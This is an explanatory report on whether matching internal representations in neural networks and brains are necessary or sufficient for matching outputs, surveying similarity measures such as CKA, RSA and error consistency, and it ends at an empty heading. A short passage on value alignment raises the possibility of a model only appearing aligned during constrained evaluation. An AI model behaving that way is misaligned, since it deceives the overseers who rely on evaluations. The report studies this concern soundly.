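# Whether aligned internal representations are necessary or sufficient for aligned outputs in neural networks and brains

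## What it means for representations and outputs to be aligned

Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems represent the same inputs alike, according to a stated measure. The systems may be two artificial neural networks, two brains, or a network and a person. Output alignment, also called behavioural or functional alignment, is the degree to which the two systems give the same responses to the same inputs. Cognitive scientists, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers all study how the two kinds of alignment are related, and many want to infer one from the other. A neuroscientist who finds that a network recognises objects about as well as a monkey does may want to conclude that it recognises them in a similar way. Whether that conclusion holds depends on whether representational alignment is necessary for output alignment. Engineers who try to change a network's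 behaviour by making its internal activity more human-like are assuming something closer to the converse, that representational alignment is sufficient. A more practical question is whether comparing two systems' representations helps to find out why one of them gave a wrong answer.

### Inputs, representations and readouts

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. An input, such as a photograph turned into a list of pixel values, enters the first layer. Each unit in that layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the total through a nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative totals with zero. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations, and they become the input to the next layer. In a network that classifies images, the last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is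 the network's answer.

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, describes representations and outputs as tables. When a network processes N inputs, the activity of a layer with D units forms a table with N rows and D columns. Each row is the representation of one input, and each column is the activity of one unit across all the inputs. The outputs form another table, with a column for each class. Outputs are easy to compare because each column has the same meaning in both networks, such as "dog" for the third column. Hidden units have no such shared meaning, so any comparison of representations first needs a rule about which differences to ignore.

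For a brain the table looks the same, but the investigator has to build it from indirect measurements. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known case in which monkeys and people looked at the same images. Electrodes recorded from the monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, a region late in the visual pathway, while functional MRI scans, which track changes in blood oxygen, recorded from the same region in people. A scan divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, each containing many neurons, so the columns of the human and monkey tables hold different kinds of measurement. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) deals with the same difficulty by comparing only how far apart each system places each pair of images. That study also kept only electrodes with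 a reliability above 0.3 across repeated viewings. The representation in a brain study is therefore a somewhat filtered sample of the activity. It also depends on timing. Human vision feeds signals back as well as forward, and Sucholutsky and colleagues point out that a network may resemble people who had to answer quickly but not people who had time to look.

Some researchers doubt that "representation" is the right word and prefer to describe intelligent behaviour as a continuous interaction between a system and its surroundings. Sucholutsky and colleagues pragmatically count internal responses as representations insofar as those responses play a representation-like role in behaviour.

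With that settled, or at least set aside, two short equations describe any of these systems:

z = f(x)

y = g(z)

A system turns an input x into an output y in two stages. The first, f, includes everything up to the point where the investigator records, and the activity recorded there is the representation, z. The second, the readout g, turns z into y. The investigator chooses where to record. In a ten-layer network, recording after layer three puts three layers in f and seven in g, while recording from early visual cortex puts most of the brain in g. A second system has its own f′ and g′. Output alignment compares g(f(x)) with g′(f′(x)), while representational alignment compares f(x) with f′(x), regardless of the readouts.

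Sucholutsky and colleagues use two sorting algorithms, bubblesort and quicksort, to illustrate how outputs can be aligned when representations are not. Bubblesort goes through a list, swaps any neighbours that are in the wrong order, and repeats until the list is sorted. Quicksort picks one item, puts everything smaller before it and everything larger after it, then does the same to each part. If both start with the list 3, 5, 1, 4, 2, bubblesort holds 3, 1, 4, 2, 5 after one pass, while quicksort holds 1, 2, 3, 5, 4 if it picks the first item. Both finish with 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and their final outputs would also match for any other list of numbers.

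The two algorithms' intermediate lists hold different information, not the same information in different notation. If the starting list is instead 5, 3, 1, 4, 2, one pass of bubblesort again gives 3, 1, 4, 2, 5, but quicksort now gives 3, 1, 4, 2, 5 instead of 1, 2, 3, 5, 4. Bubblesort's state at this stage is the same for both inputs while quicksort's differs, so no rule could translate the first algorithm's state into the second's. The example is limited because programmers wrote both algorithms to meet one specification on every possible list, and nobody writes a network's weights that way. Only experiments can show whether training produces pairs of networks that differ this much.

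### Two senses of "aligned"

In AI safety, "alignment" usually means value alignment, which Sucholutsky and colleagues describe as the goal of building a model that aligns with human values, and which they call notoriously difficult to define and measure. In this report, it means a match between two systems and implies no judgement about either. Two copies of a network that writes convincing fraud emails match perfectly in their outputs and internal representations, but they aren't aligned with human values. A program that spots tumours every radiologist misses differs from people in its outputs and may still serve their values very well.

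People tend to confuse the two senses of "aligned" because the common methods for instilling values work on outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training then pushes the first model towards answers that score well. Sucholutsky and colleagues object that observing outputs cannot show whether a model will stay aligned with people or only appears aligned during a constrained evaluation. There is a separate dispute over whether acting on human values requires human-like representations. From here on, "aligned" without a qualifier means that two systems match.

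### Necessary and sufficient

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* illustrates the standard definitions with the statement that if Nellie is an elephant, then she has a trunk. This means that being an elephant is sufficient for having a trunk or, equivalently, that having a trunk is necessary for being an elephant.

Representational alignment is necessary for output alignment if every pair of systems with matching outputs also has matching representations. It is sufficient if every pair with matching representations also has matching outputs. A single counterexample disproves either claim. A pair like the two sorting algorithms disproves necessity, and a pair with matching representations but different outputs would disprove sufficiency. Even then, the two kinds of alignment could be related, just as smoking causes lung cancer without being necessary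 or sufficient for it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes a reason for thinking that something is so from a reason why it is so. Internal activity (z) causes behaviour (y). If aligned representations were necessary for aligned outputs, we could infer in the other direction, from a system's aligned outputs to its aligned representations. That inference would give us a reason to think the representations are aligned, but it would not explain why the system gave any particular answer.

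### Four choices that change the answer

The claims that aligned representations are necessary or sufficient for aligned outputs are vague until we specify what counts as a match, at which stage, on which inputs and with which readout. People who seem to disagree about these claims have often made those choices differently.

If the standard of match requires z and z′ to be equal number for number, very few pairs of networks meet it. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) uses two looser standards. "Weak" alignment requires only that a linear map plus a constant shift turn one network's activity into the other's. "Strong" alignment requires that individual units correspond, apart from their order and scale. A looser standard makes necessity easier to defend, because more pairs count as matching internally, but it makes sufficiency harder to defend, because some of the added pairs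 will give different outputs. For example, if z′ is z with every sign flipped, the two match perfectly under weak alignment, but a readout that answers "dog" whenever the first number is positive will answer differently on them.

The readout g also matters when two representations match only approximately. If g stretches differences in z by a factor of at most K, then representations that differ by d produce outputs that differ by at most K times d. Similar representations therefore produce similar outputs when K is small, but a tiny difference may flip the answer when K is large or when the readout turns a score into a yes or a no at some threshold. For this reason, Sucholutsky and colleagues note that once alignment is imperfect, the outcome depends on the properties of the mapping from representation to output, and that alignment is best thought of as a spectrum.

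The choice of layer can make either claim trivial. Output scores are the activity of a network's last layer, so two networks that match at every layer match in output by definition. A match at one early layer establishes far less, because g still includes most of the network's computation. Klabunde and colleagues conclude that if two networks behave differently, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer alone accounts for the difference. They do not say which layer, and an investigator who records only one may miss it. Ideally, investigators would compare all the layers or brain regions of one system with all those of the other, though Sucholutsky and colleagues concede that this is often infeasible.

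How closely two networks' outputs agree depends on which inputs are tested. Two networks may agree on a thousand test photographs because the photographs are easy. Klabunde and colleagues warn that inputs unlike the training data tend to amplify differences in output, so a high score on one set of inputs does not show that the models behave alike in general. Counterexamples to necessity, which are systems with the same outputs but different representations, are easy to find if "same outputs" means the same outputs on those thousand photographs. They are harder to find if it means the same outputs on every possible input, the standard the sorting algorithms meet. Aligned representations on the tested inputs can at best be sufficient for aligned outputs on those inputs.

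Whether aligned representations are necessary or sufficient for aligned outputs probably depends most on the readout. If both systems share one readout (g′ = g), exactly equal representations (z = z′) are sufficient for equal outputs (y = y′). They are not always necessary, because a readout usually discards information. For example, a readout that outputs only which of two numbers is larger gives the same answer for 5 and 1 as for 9 and 2. Equal representations are necessary only if g never maps two different representations to the same output. If each system has its own readout, equal representations may not be sufficient. Two networks can have identical activity in every layer but the last and give opposite answers because the weights for "cat" and "dog" are swapped in the last layer of one.

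An investigator may also discard both readouts and train new ones, which changes the question to what a readout could extract from z. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes this exact. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be two representations and Y the correct answers to a task. The representations are functionally similar for that task if

I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) = I(Z₁; Y | Z₂) = 0

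I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) measures how much Z₂ reveals about the answers, Y, once Z₁ is known. When this and I(Z₁; Y | Z₂) are both zero, neither representation adds any information about Y to the other. A refined version counts only information that a permitted class of readouts, such as linear ones, can use. Two networks could pass this test and still produce different outputs if one uses its information poorly, so "functional similarity" in this sense is not the same as output alignment, despite the name.

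Restricting the class of systems can also change the answer. Yamins and Nayebi proved that for networks with no redundant units, a weak match at the last layer compared forces a strong match at the layers before it, except at parameter settings that a random draw would hit with probability zero. They argue that hard tasks push networks towards this condition by leaving few units idle. Under these assumptions, something close to the necessity claim is true. They leave for future work whether brains lack redundant units in the required sense and whether learning avoids the exceptional settings. Their result also does not extend to every measure. If two networks contain the same distinct units in different numbers of copies, a measure based on raw distances between inputs can rate them as very different. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, find that simple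 linear networks can compute the same function with different representations, or different functions with the same representations, but that networks which tolerate noise in their weights have much less freedom in how they represent a task.

### The position of Sucholutsky and colleagues

The best-known general answer comes from the paper with the sorting example, *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023). It is a Perspective, a survey that argues for a point of view, by 33 authors from cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning. It appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in October 2025. Both versions state that representational alignment is "not a prerequisite for aligned outputs, nor will it guarantee them." For the statement that outputs and representations can match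 independently of each other, the preprint cites one study and the journal version cites five.

Elsewhere in the same paper, Sucholutsky and colleagues write that if the mapping from representation to output is fixed, perfect behavioural alignment is a necessary condition of perfect representational alignment. In other words, given a fixed readout, a perfect match in representations is sufficient for a perfect match in behaviour. The four choices explain how this and the paper's general denial of sufficiency can both be true, since the denial covers systems with their own readouts, imperfect matches, and matches at early stages that later processing undoes.

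Their third, more hopeful claim is that representational alignment "could help researchers to pinpoint potential causes" when outputs are aligned or misaligned. Their reason is that early representations constrain what a system will learn to output, and what it learns to output shapes its representations in turn. The claim is tentative, and the studies they cite in that passage are about improving outputs rather than diagnosing them. Diagnosis does have a sound basis, though. If two systems give different answers to the same input, they differ in f, in g or in both, and comparing z at successive stages can show where the difference first appears. But systems with identical outputs may also differ inside, so a difference found this way could be the cause of the error or could be harmless. To tell which, someone has to change the representation and see whether the answer changes.

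## How matches between representations and between outputs are measured

Every measure of representational alignment is sensitive to some differences between systems and not to others. Most are unaffected by the order of the units, because the numbering of units within a layer is arbitrary. They differ in whether they are affected by larger changes, such as rotating the whole pattern of activity, scaling it, or applying an invertible linear map (any linear mixing and rescaling of the units that can be reversed). Two networks with identical outputs may therefore match on one measure and not on another.

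### Five measures of representational alignment

In a hypothetical example, networks A and B each have a layer with two units, and both process the same four photographs.

| Photograph | Activity in A | Activity in B |
|---|---|---|
| Black cat | 1, 1 | 10, 1 |
| White cat | 1, −1 | 10, −1 |
| Black car | −1, 1 | −10, 1 |
| White car | −1, −1 | −10, −1 |

In both networks the first unit separates cats from cars and the second separates black from white, but B's first unit responds ten times as strongly as A's. Below, Z is the table of A's activity and Z′ is B's. Each column already averages zero; with real data, investigators usually subtract each unit's average to make this true. The size of a table, ‖Z‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

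Representational similarity analysis (RSA) came from neuroscience. The investigator calculates the distance between the patterns for every pair of inputs, which gives six distances for four photographs, and then correlates one system's list of distances, d, with the other's, d′:

RSA = corr(d, d′)

In A, photographs that differ only in colour or only in object are 2 apart, and those that differ in both are 2.83 apart. In B, the distances are 2 for colour, 20 for object and 20.1 for both. The correlation between the two sets of distances is 0.50. RSA is a family of measures, and correlating the ranks of the distances instead of their values raises the score to 0.87. The original version, as Klabunde and colleagues describe it, used ranks and compared patterns by their correlation instead of by straight-line distance. With straight-line distances, rotating a set of points does not change the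 score, because the distances between them stay the same. Scaling all the distances equally does not change it either, because a correlation is unaffected by scale, but stretching a single unit does.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares similarities instead of distances. In the linear version, the similarity of two inputs is the dot product of their patterns: multiply each unit's two activities together and add up the results. If S is A's table of similarities and S′ is B's, then

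CKA = Σ SᵢⱼS′ᵢⱼ / (‖S‖ ‖S′‖)

The black cat's row is 2, 0, 0, −2 in A and 101, 99, −99, −101 in B. Multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives 404 for this row and 1,616 for the whole table. Dividing by the two sizes, 5.66 and 400.02, gives a CKA of 0.71. Rotating a representation or scaling all of it equally doesn't change linear CKA, but other linear maps can change it. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed it for comparing networks. They found that it could pair up corresponding layers of networks trained from different random starting weights, where several older measures failed.

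Procrustes distance is the gap that remains between two representations after the best possible rotation or reflection, Q, of one onto the other:

d = min over Q of ‖ZQ − Z′‖

No rotation brings A closer to B. Each photograph's pattern in A is 9 away from its counterpart in B, so the distance is √(4 × 81) = 18. Plain Procrustes distance includes differences in overall size. An angular version removes them by scaling both tables to size 1 before measuring the angle between them. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, A and B score 0.56.

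Linear predictivity is the share of the variation in one system's activity that weighted sums of the other system's units can reproduce:

linear predictivity = 1 − min over W of ‖Z′ − ZW‖² / ‖Z′‖²

Here W is any table of weights. Multiplying A's first unit by ten reproduces B exactly, so the score is 1. Applying an invertible linear map to the predicting system doesn't change the score, because the fitted W can reverse the map. Applying such a map to the target system can change the score, because stretching one of the target's units gives that unit a larger share of the total variation. Predicting B from A may therefore give a different score than predicting A from B. Careful investigators fit W on some inputs and calculate the score on others, because a map with enough weights can fit almost anything.

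Unlike the other four measures, stitching uses a network's readout. The investigator joins the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another with a small connector. The original weights stay frozen while the connector is trained on the correct answers or on the second network's own outputs, and the investigator then compares the hybrid's accuracy with the second network's. A small drop in accuracy means that the second network's readout can use the first network's representation. The result depends on the connector's design. Klabunde and colleagues report that connectors for convolutional networks generally mix the units at each image position without moving information between positions. A linear connector can compensate for any invertible linear transformation of the representation. Stitching also ignores whatever the second readout does not use, so it is arguably a test of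 behaviour, and Klabunde and colleagues list it among the functional measures. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) treats it as a measure of compatibility between representations, not of similarity.

| Measure | Rotation | Overall scaling | Any invertible linear map | Result for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, straight-line distances | Ignored | Ignored | Counted | 0.50 |
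| Linear CKA | Ignored | Ignored | Counted | 0.71 |
| Procrustes distance | Ignored | Counted, except in the angular version | Counted | 18 (angular score 0.56) |
| Linear predictivity | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored in the predicting system only | 1 |
| Stitching, linear connector | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored | No loss of accuracy |

Suppose B's readout divides the first unit by ten and then does exactly what A's readout does, so the two networks give the same outputs. Their representations also match under linear predictivity, which is consistent with the claim that matching representations are necessary for matching outputs. The representations match less well under CKA, so by that measure the pair is a mild counterexample to the claim.

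The argument for ignoring all invertible maps is that the next layer can undo any of them without changing what the network does. Kornblith and colleagues accept this but raise two objections. First, if a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, a measure that ignores every invertible map gives practically any representation the same score. With four photographs and four units, for example, some invertible map turns almost any table of activity into almost any other. In practice, some convolutional layers do have more units than the training set has images. Second, training depends on scale. Gradient descent, the usual training method, learns fastest along the directions in which activity varies most, and networks trained from different starting weights develop similar directions of large variation. A measure that ignores scale misses this similarity.

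### Low scores without a change in behaviour, and high scores without the information

Because CKA relies on dot products, inputs with unusually large activity can dominate it. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) proved that moving some of the inputs in a copy of a representation further and further in one direction makes the CKA between the copy and the original fall towards a limit. That limit depends mainly on ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of inputs in the smaller of the two groups, moved or unmoved. If only one input out of tens of thousands moves, the limit is close to zero. The outputs can still stay the same if the next layer gives no weight to that direction.

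They tested this on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They took the network's activity for 10,000 training images and shifted the activity for one whole class in a direction that kept it on the correct side of every boundary between classes. CKA dropped quickly to about zero, although a single linear classifier still sorted both the original and the shifted activity with more than 90% accuracy. Shifting the activity for just one image had a similar effect, but required a much larger shift.

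Davari and colleagues then retrained the network to produce chosen patterns of CKA scores between its layers, while a second training term kept its outputs close to the originals. They made the layers look almost identical, then very different, and then arranged the scores into pictures of a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot. Accuracy started at 85.9% and fell no lower than 84.3%, which occurred with a nonlinear version of CKA. In one altered network they examined, training had pushed part of a single class far away from everything else. This is the change their theorem describes, although they had not specified it in training.

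These experiments compared layers within one network, and similar accuracy is a weaker standard than identical outputs. Davari and colleagues say they do not mean to discredit CKA, since many applications may never encounter such shifts. Some do, as in earlier work they cite, where a few dominant images produced the high CKA scores between the later layers of large networks. Davari and colleagues also found high CKA between the early layers of a properly trained network, a network trained on random labels and an untrained network, even though the filters in those layers looked nothing alike.

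Two representations can also score high when one lacks information the other has. If B's second unit is silenced, both cats produce 10, 0 and both cars produce −10, 0, so no readout can tell black from white. Yet the CKA between this damaged copy and the original B is 0.99995, far above the 0.71 between A and B, which hold the same information. CKA barely drops because colour accounts for so little of B's activity. The angular Procrustes score falls further, to 0.94.

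Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, found the same problem with real brain recordings. They started with random noise and adjusted it step by step to raise its similarity score with electrode recordings from monkeys, using five datasets in turn. As they adjusted the noise, they tested whether a linear classifier could read task information from it. In one dataset, monkeys had to attend to either the colour or the motion of moving dots. On these recordings, the scores from CKA and simple linear regression both approached 1 before the noise carried as much information as the recordings about which task the monkey was doing. Testing the regression on held-out conditions and penalising large weights did not always prevent this.

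Their explanation uses principal components, the directions in which activity varies, ranked by how much it varies along each. When they scrambled one component, CKA fell roughly in proportion to the square of that component's variance. A measure closely related to Procrustes distance fell in proportion to the variance itself. A component with a tenth of another's variance therefore has about a hundredth of the effect on CKA, however much the task depends on it.

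Cloos and colleagues found no single score that indicates a good match across all datasets. An angular Procrustes score above 0.5 was enough to recover most of the task information in one dataset, while another required more than 0.8. When they compared trained recurrent networks with two of the recordings, the measures gave different answers about which networks were most like the brain. On the dataset where they examined how the measures relate, a high angular Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA score, but not the reverse. Optimizing noise to score highly on one measure is an extreme test, but it shows that a high CKA or regression score alone does not prove that a model contains the information a task needs.

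The measures may agree better on networks that nobody has manipulated. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* compared 64 vision models on 23 image datasets and found that average CKA and RSA scores for pairs of models were highly correlated. Pairs with very high or very low average similarity kept roughly the same score across datasets, while the scores of pairs with moderate similarity varied much more. A moderate CKA score on one set of photographs is therefore a rather weak predictor of the same two models' score on satellite images.

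### Comparing outputs

The crudest way to compare two systems' outputs is to compare their accuracies. Two systems that are each right 90% of the time may fail on the same items or on entirely different ones, so equal accuracy is weak evidence that their outputs align.

Item-by-item agreement is the share of inputs to which two systems give the same answer. It can be measured without knowing which answers are correct. However, two systems that are each 90% accurate must agree on at least 80% of items, even if they never make a mistake on the same one. High agreement between accurate systems may therefore only reflect that both are usually right.

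Error consistency corrects for this. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced it for comparing people with neural networks, adapting Cohen's kappa, an older statistic for agreement between human raters. First, score each response as right or wrong. The observed overlap, c_obs, is the share of items on which both systems are right or both are wrong. The overlap expected by chance, for systems with accuracies p₁ and p₂ whose errors are independent, is

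c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

and error consistency is the share of the remaining room that the systems fill:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

If two systems are each 90% accurate, c_exp is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they are both right or both wrong on 98% of items, κ is (0.98 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.89. In a test of 100 items, each system would then make ten mistakes, nine of them on the same items. If they were both right or both wrong on only 82% of items, κ would be zero.

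Geirhos and colleagues used existing data from an experiment in which ten people sorted altered photographs, each shown for a fifth of a second, into 16 categories. They gave the same images to 16 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The consistency between people and networks was close to zero for line drawings and for images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The networks were more consistent with one another than the people were with one another.

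They argue that two systems with the same strategy should fail on the same items, and that consistent errors are therefore necessary for a shared strategy, though not sufficient. This assumes that the strategy causes the errors. Lapses of attention would lead even two people who recognise objects in the same way to make errors on different items.

In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret κ as the share of responses that one system copies from the other, assuming it answers the rest independently at the same accuracy. In the example above, copying eight-ninths of the responses produces exactly 98% overlap.

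This reading does not hold when the two systems' accuracies differ. Suppose one system is right 90% of the time and the other 60%. They can both be right or both be wrong on at most 70% of items, which happens when the better system fails only where the worse one also fails. Chance alone would give 58%, so κ cannot exceed 0.29. If only one system is perfect, κ is zero whatever the other's accuracy, and if both are perfect, κ is undefined. Klein and colleagues recommend choosing images that people get right about half the time, because κ then equals the copied share whatever the network's accuracy.

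They also found the scores noisier than earlier reports implied. Even with 400 images, the 95% confidence interval for κ was about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the difference between people and machines in an influential benchmark. When they recalculated published results with confidence intervals, the general gap between people and networks remained, but many reported differences between networks did not.

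Error consistency also treats all wrong answers alike. If one system calls a cat a dog and another calls it a truck, they count as agreeing. Misclassification Agreement, described in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026), takes only the items that both systems get wrong and calculates kappa on their wrong answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) proposed a broader correction for language models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Their measure, CAPA, replaces the observed overlap with the probability that two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. It counts different mistakes as disagreement and takes the models' confidence into account. A model that splits its probability equally between two options has an overlap of only 0.5 even with itself.

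Confidence matters because a single top answer can mislead in both directions. Goel and colleagues give the example of two models that assign probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51, and 0.51 and 0.49, to the same two options. Their answers differ although they are almost equally undecided. Two other models, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and 0.51 and 0.49, give the same answer with very different confidence. Kullback-Leibler divergence compares the probabilities directly:

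KL(p‖q) = Σ p(c) log(p(c)/q(c))

where p(c) and q(c) are the probabilities that the two systems give to answer c. It is zero only when all the probabilities match. With natural logarithms, it is about 0.0008 for the two undecided models and 0.62 for the pair that agree on the answer. Swapping p and q generally changes the result, and the divergence becomes infinite if q rules out an answer that p allows. The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each system with the average of the two. Neither divergence corrects for accuracy, and neither is easy to use with people, who normally give one answer and no probabilities.

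### Similarity judgments as evidence about representations

Researchers cannot record a person's representations as completely as a network's, so they often ask people which things seem alike. In the largest such experiment, THINGS odd-one-out, participants saw three of 1,854 object photographs at a time and chose the one that fit least well. They made 4.7 million choices in total.

Each choice is an output. To use it as evidence about representations, the investigator has to assume a readout. The usual assumption is that a person finds the most similar pair and rejects the remaining picture, with some randomness. Let S(b,c) be the similarity of pictures b and c in the person's representation, and let T set the amount of randomness. Rejecting picture a then has the weight

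w(a) = exp(S(b,c)/T)

The weights for rejecting b and c depend in the same way on the pair that would remain. The probability of choosing a is its share of the total weight:

P(a) = w(a) / (w(a) + w(b) + w(c))

Researchers estimate S from millions of choices. Some models place each of the 1,854 objects directly in a space that fits the choices, and researchers use that space as a stand-in for the human representation.

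If the assumed readout is wrong, the inferred representation will be too. People may also use different features to judge similarity than to name objects. When a study reports that a network has human-like representations because it predicts human similarity judgments, the study has directly established only output alignment on a similarity task.

Even that evidence may not identify the right model. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested this with simulated participants whose representations they knew. To create them, they fitted a linear map to the final representation of each of 20 vision models to best predict 4.5 million of the human choices. They then set T for each model so that its choices were as variable as people's. Human choices vary enough that the majority answer of the other participants predicted one participant's answer only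 67.8% of the time.

Next, Avitan and Golan used one of the fitted models to generate artificial choices. They reset all 20 models, including the one that generated the data, to their original representations and fitted new linear maps to these choices. If predictive accuracy identifies the underlying representation, the model that generated the data should predict held-out choices best. They repeated this test 600 times at each of 18 dataset sizes.

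With a few thousand choices, the right model fit best less than 20% of the time. With 100,000, a typical size for a small experiment, it fit best less than half the time, and even with 4.2 million, less than 80% of the time. Guessing would succeed 5% of the time, so the scores do carry information. But if one of these models had produced a set of real judgments, the best-fitting candidate would have been the wrong one in more than a fifth of cases, even with 4.2 million judgments.

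Some models had more adjustable weights than others, but giving every model the same number did not help. The problem also extended beyond near-identical models. In a larger set of 30, the best-matching model came from the same broad family of training methods as the model that generated the data only 73.7% of the time. Some models repeatedly gave the best match to data that other models had generated, especially a version of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. The models that failed to be the best match for their own data tended to be those in which the linear map had most changed the distances between images. Fitting had made their choices look more human, but also easier for other models to reproduce.

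Restricting or removing the linear map made the right model easier to identify but made the models less accurate at predicting human choices. Kornblith and colleagues had earlier found that flexible measures were poor at matching layers, but they had not scored them on held-out inputs, so overfitting could have been the cause. Avitan and Golan did use held-out images, and flexible maps still made the right model harder to identify. Their simulations covered only one behavioural task, and they caution that the trade-off may be milder or more severe for brain recordings, which contain many continuous measurements instead of a single choice. The correct model was always among the candidates, which made their test easier than real research in one respect. They suggest choosing images on which the candidate models make different predictions, because more judgments of randomly chosen images add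 little once fitting has made the models' predictions similar.

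## The mathematical case that equal outputs do not require equal representations

Small linear networks can produce the same outputs from different representations, and the proof takes one line of algebra. The scope of this result is harder to settle, because some pairs of networks that differ under one measure of representational similarity match under another, and extra conditions on the networks rule out other counterexamples.

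### One product, many pairs of weights

A two-layer linear network multiplies its input x by a table of weights W₁ to produce the hidden layer's activity z, then multiplies z by a second table W₂ to produce the output:

z = W₁x

y = W₂z = W₂W₁x

There is no nonlinear function, so the network can compute only weighted sums of its inputs. Theorists study it anyway because they can solve it exactly. The argument against necessity has four premises:

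1. The output depends on the two tables only through their product, W₂W₁.
2. If Q is any invertible table of numbers, replacing W₁ by QW₁ and W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the product unchanged, because Q⁻¹ and Q cancel.
3. The representation depends on W₁ alone, so this replacement changes it from z to Qz.
4. A reasonable measure of representational alignment counts at least some changes from z to Qz as differences.

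Two networks can therefore give the same output for every possible input even if their representations do not match. The first three premises are algebra, and only the fourth is open to dispute.

For a small example, suppose that W₁ leaves the input as it is and W₂ adds the two hidden units together. The inputs (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1) then produce the outputs 1, 1 and 2. Let Q = diag(10, 0.1), which multiplies the first hidden unit by 10 and the second by 0.1. The new readout multiplies the first unit by 0.1 and the second by 10 before adding them, so the outputs are still 1, 1 and 2. The distances between the hidden patterns are very different, and they change again if Q is diag(0.1, 10):

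| Pair of inputs | Original | Q = diag(10, 0.1) | Q = diag(0.1, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) and (0,1) | 1.41 | 10.0005 | 10.0005 |
| (1,0) and (1,1) | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| (0,1) and (1,1) | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |

In the original network, the representation of (1,1) is equally far from those of (1,0) and (0,1). With Q = diag(10, 0.1), it is a hundred times closer to that of (1,0) than to that of (0,1), and with Q = diag(0.1, 10), it is a hundred times closer to that of (0,1). The RSA score between the two altered networks is −0.50, even though their outputs are identical for every input.

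Linear predictivity between any two of these networks is still 1, so a defender of necessity could reject the fourth premise and use that measure instead. This defence works for these networks but fails when the hidden layers hold different information. Suppose two networks predict a house's price from its floor area and a number for its door colour, and the price depends only on the area. The first network's hidden layer holds only the area. The second network's hidden layer has one unit for area + 5 × colour and another for colour, and its readout subtracts five times the second unit from the first. Both networks predict the same price for every house, but no map of any kind could recover the colour from the first network's hidden layer.

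### Four classes of solution

Braun and colleagues derived every set of weights that gives a two-layer linear network the lowest possible squared error on its training data. They assumed nothing about the structure of the data and required only that the hidden layer be at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output layers. Their analysis divides what a network could detect in an input into relevant, irrelevant and unobserved parts. In the house example, floor area is relevant and door colour is irrelevant. The town is unobserved if every house in the training data is in the same one.

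They then sorted the solutions into four classes by what else the weights minimise. X is the table of training inputs, so W₁X is the hidden activity for every input. The similarity table contains the dot product of the hidden patterns for each pair of inputs, as in linear CKA.

| Class | Minimised in addition to training error | Similarity table |
|---|---|---|
| General linear solutions | Nothing | Almost free |
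| Least-squares solutions | ‖W₂W₁‖² | Almost free |
| Minimum representation-norm solutions | ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Fixed by the training data |
| Minimum weight-norm solutions | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Fixed by the training data |

The least-squares solutions are the strongest counterexample to the claim that aligned representations are necessary for aligned outputs. They all share the same product W₂W₁, so they produce the same output for every possible input, including inputs unlike the training data. Yet their hidden layers are as unconstrained as those of the general solutions. Hidden units can hold irrelevant information as long as the readout can cancel it, as it does with door colour.

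In each of the two minimum-norm classes, the training data determine the hidden patterns up to a rotation or reflection. Individual units can look arbitrary, but the distances between the hidden patterns for different inputs are the same in every network of that class. Braun and colleagues call such representations task-specific, and they call a representation task-agnostic if its similarity table depends on the network's particular weights. The two classes generally have different similarity tables, but the tables match when the input features are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

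A task with 16 items, such as a pea, arranged in a hierarchy shows how freely a task-agnostic layer can represent its inputs. Each item's input was a random vector, and the network had to report the item's place in the hierarchy through 31 outputs, such as whether it was alive, a plant or furry. Some weights solve the task and also make the 16-by-16 table of hidden activity look like an elephant when plotted as an image. In the network with these weights, the similarities between items' hidden activity patterns showed no trace of the hierarchy. In the minimum representation-norm solution to the same task, items closer together in the hierarchy had more similar patterns.

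The freedom to vary representations without changing outputs also affects scores on standard measures. Braun and colleagues randomly nudged the weights of networks on a small regression task, returning the networks to a solution after each nudge. RSA scores involving a task-agnostic network fluctuated unpredictably, even between networks computing the same function. Linear predictivity was lowest when predicting a task-agnostic layer from a task-specific one, because the task-agnostic layer also held irrelevant information. They suggest the same freedom could explain representational drift, the gradual change in neural activity that occurs while behaviour stays stable.

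### Why noise in the weights matters and noise in the inputs does not

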